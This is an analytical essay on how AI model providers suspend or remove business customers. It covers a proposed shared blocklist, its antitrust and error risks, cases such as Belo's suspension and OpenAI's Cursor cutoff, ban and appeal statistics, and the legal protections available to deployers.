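Each entry lists the shop's name, owners, address and tax number, and the reason for the entry. A bank's search also finds shops with similar names or shared owners.

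An entry is a warning, not a ban, so a bank may still take the shop on, though most refuse. Listed shops tend to end up with specialist payment companies that charge higher fees and hold back part of the takings in case customers demand refunds.

The usual complaints are about errors. Mastercard doesn't check whether an entry is accurate. Only the bank that made the entry can ask for its removal, normally because it made a mistake or because a shop listed for poor security has since met the standard. The shop is no longer the bank's customer, so the bank has little reason to spend time on the request, and Mastercard can penalise a bank that fails to list a shop it should have listed. Many owners first learn about their entry when another bank turns them down. Entries are tied to people, so a restaurant owner may find that her new bookshop can't take cards because of what happened at the restaurant.

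#### Why the list would be weaker for AI

Every bank that handles Mastercard payments has to follow Mastercard's rules, but no company can set rules for every AI provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could start a shared list of businesses that have lost access, but they could not make ByteDance or Mistral consult it. A business on the list could also download an open-weight model, while a shop that can't take cards has no equivalent option.

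The providers would also have to agree on what to list. OpenAI described its action against FoloToy as a suspension, so a list of only permanent removals would have left FoloToy out. A list of every suspension would include companies that had fixed a minor fault within a week. A sensible compromise would be to list permanent removals and any suspension still in force after, say, 60 days, and to delete a suspension from the list as soon as the provider restores access.

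The reason a business was removed matters as much as its name, because providers' policies differ so much that a business may break one company's rules while obeying another's, as Klyman's comparison suggests. A provider that permits campaigning need not worry about a political consultancy removed for running a campaign chatbot, but every provider should worry about a toymaker that switched off its filters. The list should therefore cover only conduct that every member forbids, with a short description of the evidence.

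### The competition objection

A shared list lets a few large companies decide who can build on the best models. Some of these companies also sell tutors, coding tools and assistants. If one provider could keep a rival product off its competitors' models as well as its own, it would have a strong motive to find violations.

American courts have long been wary of such arrangements. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and circulated the names of shops that refused to cooperate. The designers argued that copying was wrong and that they were only protecting themselves. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, partly because the guild acted as a private court, trying and punishing offenders.

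An earlier case points to a safer design. Cement makers in the 1920s often promised builders a fixed price for all the cement a particular job would need. When the market price rose, some builders ordered far more than the job required. The makers exchanged details of these contracts to spot the inflated orders, but did not agree on what anyone should do with the information. In 1925 the Supreme Court found nothing unlawful in the exchange.

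AI providers could copy the cement makers by reporting what a deployer did and letting each member decide for itself how to respond. Lantern works this way. Technology companies have used the programme since 2023 to exchange signals about accounts that break their child-safety rules, and each company makes its own inquiries before acting on a signal. However, separate decisions can add up to a boycott without any agreement. A provider that refuses a listed toymaker loses only one small customer, while one that accepts it takes the blame if the next bear is also unsafe, so most would refuse, as most banks do.

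A law that required providers to consult a public register, as Williams and colleagues suggest, would largely remove the antitrust risk. It would also let a government cut a business off from every major model with a single decision, so judges would need the power to overrule the officials who run the register.

### The error objection

Any scheme will sometimes remove an innocent deployer, and a shared list makes that mistake more damaging. A wrongful removal would cost the company in the earlier illustration $50,000 if it could switch to another provider, but it would lose its entire $1,000,000 business if every usable provider obeyed a shared list. The larger loss also makes the threat of removal a stronger deterrent to guilty deployers.

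A small error rate can also put many innocent companies on the list. Suppose providers serve 100,000 deployers, of which 500 deserve removal, and catch 400 of these. If they also wrongly remove one in a thousand of the other 99,500, that adds about 100 names. About a fifth of the companies on the list would then be innocent, and a provider that treated every entry as proof would refuse to serve them.

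A shared list would also penalise careful companies for buying from several providers. Normally, a deployer that buys from three providers still has two if one removes it by mistake. With a shared list, it would lose all three. If each provider has a 1 per cent chance of making that mistake in a year, the deployer's chance of losing all three is nearly 3 per cent.

To avoid MATCH's faults, an AI provider should tell a company before listing it, attach the evidence, and let someone else correct the record. A credit file is a better model. In the United States, a person who disputes an entry can require the credit agency to investigate, normally within 30 days, and the agency must delete what it can't verify. Few AI deployers would have that right today, because the law protects individual consumers, not businesses. Five years is also too long to keep an entry, because an AI company may replace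 its model, its filters and half its staff within a year. Entries could instead lapse after a year unless the provider renewed them with new evidence. A year would still have covered the whole period in which FoloToy rebuilt its bear.

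## Whether providers can use the power of removal fairly

An innocent company ends up on a shared list only after a provider has wrongly removed it. On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American company whose app handles international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Mint reported that the notice cited "a high volume of signals" that violated the usage policy, but did not name a rule or describe the signals. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that he could appeal only by filling in a Google form.

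Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's complaint went viral, told him it had investigated the appeal, and apologised. Molina called the case a "false positive" and credited X with the result. The appeal form might have worked without the publicity, but a company with no online following would have had nothing else to try.

Belo's staff used these accounts for their own work, so its customers may have noticed little. A deployer whose product runs on the model would suffer more. If the provider mistakenly suspended the hypothetical homework tutor for 15 hours from early morning, 50,000 pupils would lose it for the school day and that evening.

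### What the ban figures show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of bans and appeals in its online Transparency Hub.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Anthropic, February 2025 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | Anthropic, August 2025 |
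| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | Anthropic, July 2026 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. The published figures could mean that Anthropic began using a less accurate detector, that its reviewers became more generous, or that one bad batch of bans accounts for much of the rise.

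They also can't give an error rate, because most owners of banned accounts never appeal. Suppose every overturned ban was a mistake. If everyone who didn't appeal had broken the rules, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.4 per cent of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number was about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between the two, since a person with a legitimate account has more reason to appeal than a spammer with a hundred fake ones. But reviewers may also reject good appeals, and neither estimate includes those mistakes.

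The figures are even less informative about deployers. A banned account could belong to a teenager on a free plan or to a company with a million users, and Anthropic doesn't separate the two. Some of the bans may have nothing to do with safety, since Anthropic also enforces a policy on which countries it serves.

A provider could get a much better estimate of how often its decisions against business customers are wrong by giving a random sample of them to reviewers who had not seen them before. If the reviewers found 15 mistakes in 500 decisions, the true error rate would probably lie between about 2 and 5 per cent. This estimate would cover companies that never appealed. The provider could publish it along with the median time it took to restore access, which may matter as much to a small company as the error rate.

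### The Cursor decision

A provider usually wants to correct a mistake. It has less reason to reconsider a removal that helps its own business.

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI, Musk's AI company. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the platform, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

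OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI set the cut-off for 12 November, 76 days after the announcement, and said this was the maximum notice the contract provided. Until then, it would not supply Cursor with any new models, including Astra, its most capable.

OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking a rule. A provider can reasonably consider an owner's record, as banks do through Mastercard's database, but here the owner's other companies had broken the terms, and the penalty would have fallen on Cursor's customers.

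OpenAI also stood to gain, because it sells its own coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, argues that the decision strengthened Codex by removing a leading alternative way to use OpenAI's models. IDC also points to *distillation*, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Cursor could have collected many programming answers from OpenAI's models, and SpaceX could have used them to improve its own model, Grok. This would break OpenAI's terms and help a competitor, so OpenAI could have had the same concern whether it was enforcing a contract or protecting its market.

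Shah and Kalia, in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, describe the decision as an escalation of the feud between Musk, who leads SpaceX, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Musk had lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI earlier that year. He responded to news of the cutoff by saying he "couldn't care less", while one of Cursor's founders said the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter.

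#### What happened on 12 November

Cursor kept its access. OpenAI extended it on the day of the deadline and set no new one, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies' teams.

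If SpaceX accepted those protections because it was about to lose access, the threat worked much as a graded sanction should. OpenAI may instead have changed its mind for commercial reasons. Clubic repeats guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing capacity. Nobody has confirmed either. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that neither company disclosed the financial terms. OpenAI also hasn't published any details of the new protections, so outsiders can't judge whether they address the concern it raised in August.

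Anthropic's conduct raises a similar doubt. IDC notes that Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy it in 2025. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. When SpaceX bought Cursor, Anthropic instead promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Both buyers had competing models, but Anthropic rents data centres from SpaceX. IDC infers that this relationship influenced the decision. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also have treated the two cases differently because OpenAI was a closer rival than SpaceX.

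### Whether large customers get more patience

A provider that closes the account of a start-up spending $500 a month loses $6,000 a year. If the customer spends $5 million a month, the provider loses $60 million a year, and the customer's lawyers will probably object immediately. No published study compares how providers treat large and small deployers that break the same rule, but the known cases show how much removals can vary.

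| Customer | Ground the provider gave | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belo, a financial app | Unspecified signals of violations | None reported | Access restored after a public complaint |
| FoloToy, a toymaker | Violation of OpenAI's policies | None reported | Access still revoked when PIRG later asked |
| Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX bought for $60 billion | The record of its new owner's other companies | 76 days, then an extension | New contract, with access to better models |

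These cases differ in size, but also in the reason for concern and the scope of the sanction. The danger to children justified acting quickly against FoloToy, while OpenAI feared something that Cursor might do in future. Microsoft disabled only particular services for one Israeli military unit and left the rest of the contract in place. This may have been favouritism towards a government, or the kind of narrow sanction that every customer ought to receive.

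In its October 2026 filing for a public share offering, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This revenue came in before Anthropic limited or ended their access. Anthropic expects the share to fall because it expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September, and it warns investors that revenue growth may suffer.

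The estimate shows that Anthropic has acted against customers who were together worth a great deal to it, but not whether they were a few large companies or many thousands of small accounts, or how long Anthropic waited before acting. To answer the charge of favouritism, a provider could let an outside auditor compare cases involving the same violation and measure the time from the first credible flag to the first sanction. If sanctions took four times as long for the top tenth of customers by spending as for the rest, the provider would have to explain why.

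A provider could justify treating large and small companies somewhat differently. Suddenly cutting off an AI tutor with two million pupils disrupts more lives than cutting off one with two hundred, so the larger company might get more time to move its users elsewhere. But the larger product also exposes more children to the fault, so the provider should restrict it sooner, even if full removal comes later.

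### What a fair procedure would include

Activists and academics worked out most of the usual safeguards against unfair removal with social media in mind. The Santa Clara Principles, which they published in 2018, ask platforms to publish how many posts they remove and accounts they suspend, tell users which rule they broke, and offer an appeal to a person who took no part in the original decision. A deployer needs all of these, as well as time to correct the fault and some protection for the people who depend on its product.

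Belo could not answer its notice because it didn't know what it had supposedly done. A useful notice would identify the account, the rule, the dates and a few of the concerning requests. Providers worry that explanations help cheats evade detection, but a deployer already has its own requests, so the provider can show it several without revealing how the classifier found them. Under zero data retention, the provider may be able to give only times and categories.

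The notice should also explain why the provider chose this sanction over a milder one. Anthropic didn't tell Belo why the alleged violations required suspending the whole organisation. If they had come from one employee's account, suspending only that account would have let about 60 people keep working.

The invented scheme sets deadlines for correcting faults by how serious they are, but the deadlines should also allow for how long the repair takes. An engineer can add a missing AI notice in an afternoon, while a company that has to hire and train someone to review tenancy decisions may need a month. A right to correct makes little sense when the provider objects to a company's owner, as in Cursor's case, because the company can't change its owner's past. The provider can still state what new contract terms or technical controls would satisfy it, and OpenAI and SpaceX apparently found some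 by December.

A deployer that has been removed, or suspended for more than a few days, should be able to appeal to someone the provider doesn't employ, such as an arbitrator whose fee both sides pay. The people who made the decision may be reluctant to admit that it was wrong. A reviewer in another department would be less committed to it, but would still work for a company that may profit from the removal. The arbitrator would need access to the evidence and the power to order reinstatement.

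Cost limits how many people can have such a hearing. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026, the reviews would take about 100,000 hours, or six months of full-time work for roughly 110 people. A large provider can afford that, but it can't afford a day before an arbitrator for every banned account. It would have to reserve the outside appeal for businesses whose products serve other people.

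**Continuity for end users.** A school that buys the homework tutor would lose the service if the company lost access for breaking a rule, even though the school had broken none. Constantin reports that the Cursor notice included a partial solution. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by supplying their own API keys, at standard prices and under their own contracts with OpenAI. This works for programmers, and perhaps for a large school district with technical staff, but it is unlikely to help the parent of a six-year-old.

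The provider can help other users by giving them notice too, and by letting the company export its prompts, fine-tuning data and stored conversations. Belo's staff feared that they had lost theirs. A deployer can prepare by testing its product on a second model before it needs one. Molina drew a similar lesson, though he noted that switching providers would mean losing conversation histories and the processes that staff had built around Claude.

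For some products, a data export isn't enough. If an app reminds diabetic patients to take insulin, the provider should keep the reminders running while it blocks everything else, or wait to remove access until a clinic has taken over. The patients didn't choose to have the service depend on a single supplier, though the deployer shouldn't have built it that way.

### What the law requires

Most deployers get whatever notice the provider's contract gives them, and small customers can rarely negotiate it. European law offers some protection in related fields, and one regulation seems at first to cover this problem.

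#### The EU's platform-to-business regulation

Regulation 2019/1150 protects businesses that sell through online platforms, such as a hotel on a booking site or a developer in an app store. A platform that restricts or suspends one of these businesses must give it a statement of reasons by the time the measure takes effect. The statement must cite the specific facts and the contract term the platform relies on. If the platform ends the whole service, it must normally give at least 30 days' notice, though not if the law requires it to act sooner or the business has repeatedly broken the terms. The business can use the platform's internal complaints process to clarify the facts, and the platform must restore access without undue delay if it reverses its decision.

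The notice that Belo received would probably have failed this test, but the regulation almost certainly doesn't cover an ordinary model API. It applies to services that help businesses start direct transactions with consumers, as a booking site does for hotels. OpenAI's API only supplies a component of the tutor. A directory of apps inside a chatbot is a closer match, at least if people can buy goods or services through the apps. A company could therefore have a right to reasons when a provider removes its app from the directory, but not when the same provider closes its API account.

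In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground. The proposal would keep some provisions for a transitional period, including those on suspension and complaints. It is separate from the law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The regulation continues to apply until the European Parliament and the member states agree to repeal it.

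The main newer law, the Digital Services Act, requires companies that host users' content to explain why they remove content or suspend an account. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai, its chatbot, so it apparently doesn't think the Act covers its API.

#### Cloud contracts and long relationships

The EU's Data Act has let customers of cloud services switch supplier on two months' notice since September 2025. Nobody has ruled on whether a model API counts as such a service, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Even if it does, the switching rules would not have helped Cursor, because they protect a customer that leaves its provider, and in this case OpenAI chose to end the supply.

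European developers who used Cursor had almost no statutory protection. The Next Web concludes that they had none, but under another part of the Data Act some contract terms are presumed unfair, including terms that let the stronger party end a contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. This part covers terms about data that one side has imposed on the other, so a small deployer would first have to show that its API contract qualified. Cursor would have had more trouble showing this because it had a custom agreement.

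Some national laws go further. In France, a company that abruptly ends an established commercial relationship can owe damages unless it gives written notice that reflects the relationship's length. It can end the relationship without notice if the other side has seriously failed to perform. Cursor had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years, so a French company in its position could have argued that it was owed notice, if the contract and the courts allowed it to rely on French law against an American supplier.

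#### Competition law

Competition law may forbid a powerful company from cutting off a customer for the wrong reasons. In the 1970s United Brands, which sold Chiquita bananas, stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had taken part in an advertising campaign for a competing brand. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1978 that a dominant company may not stop supplying a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders.

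A deployer that lost access after joining a rival of its provider could make a similar complaint. It would first have to prove that the provider was dominant, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models. Cursor, for example, kept access to Anthropic's models and its owner's. German law also protects companies that depend heavily on one supplier, even if that supplier doesn't dominate the whole market. This might help a deployer that had spent years adapting its product to a single model.

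American courts give suppliers more freedom. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that owned three of the four mountains at Aspen and had stopped offering a joint ticket with the fourth. In 2004 the Court described that case as at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. To win, an American deployer would need strong evidence that the provider had monopoly power and, usually, that it gave up a profitable arrangement to harm competition.

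Even a dominant provider could defend a removal that it needed for safety, but it would have to produce evidence of the danger and show that a lesser measure would not have worked. A fair procedure would have required much the same from the start. A lawsuit can take years, however, and a start-up without a product may not last that long. Most deployers would benefit more from a public authority that could review a removal within days than from the chance of damages later.

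### When notice prolongs the harm

A dangerous product stays in use throughout the notice period. If the homework tutor mishandles one session in a thousand, the five school days' notice in the invented scheme would allow about 150 more bad sessions, and the 76 days that Cursor received would allow more than 1,600. A dishonest company can also use the time to destroy records or copy as many of the model's answers as it can.

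Whether a provider should wait depends on how sure it is and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *g* be the chance that the deployer really is at fault, *h* the daily harm from leaving a faulty product running, and *u* the daily loss from stopping a sound one. Suspending first does less expected damage if:

*g* × *h* > (1 − *g*) × *u*

If the harm is four times the loss, as it might be with a toy that appears to be telling children how to light matches, the provider should act once it is more than 20 per cent sure. If the loss is nine times the harm, as it might be with a hospital's scheduling assistant that has omitted an AI notice, the provider should wait until it is more than 90 per cent sure. Providers can't measure harm and loss precisely, but these examples show why one notice period can't suit every case.

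An immediate suspension can still be fair if a quick review follows, as in the invented scheme's emergency procedure. If the provider is wrong, the deployer's loss grows with each day it waits for a decision. A provider that decides appeals within a day can therefore justify suspending on weaker evidence than one that takes three weeks.

The provider can also reduce the harm done during the notice period. If its own filter stopped 80 per cent of the tutor's bad answers, about 30 a week would get through instead of 150. OpenAI did something similar when it let Cursor keep the existing models but withheld Astra. It also chose the longest notice in the contract, which suggests that it didn't regard misuse of the existing models as urgent. A provider that claims an emergency should be able to explain why it left the customer's access open for two and a half months.
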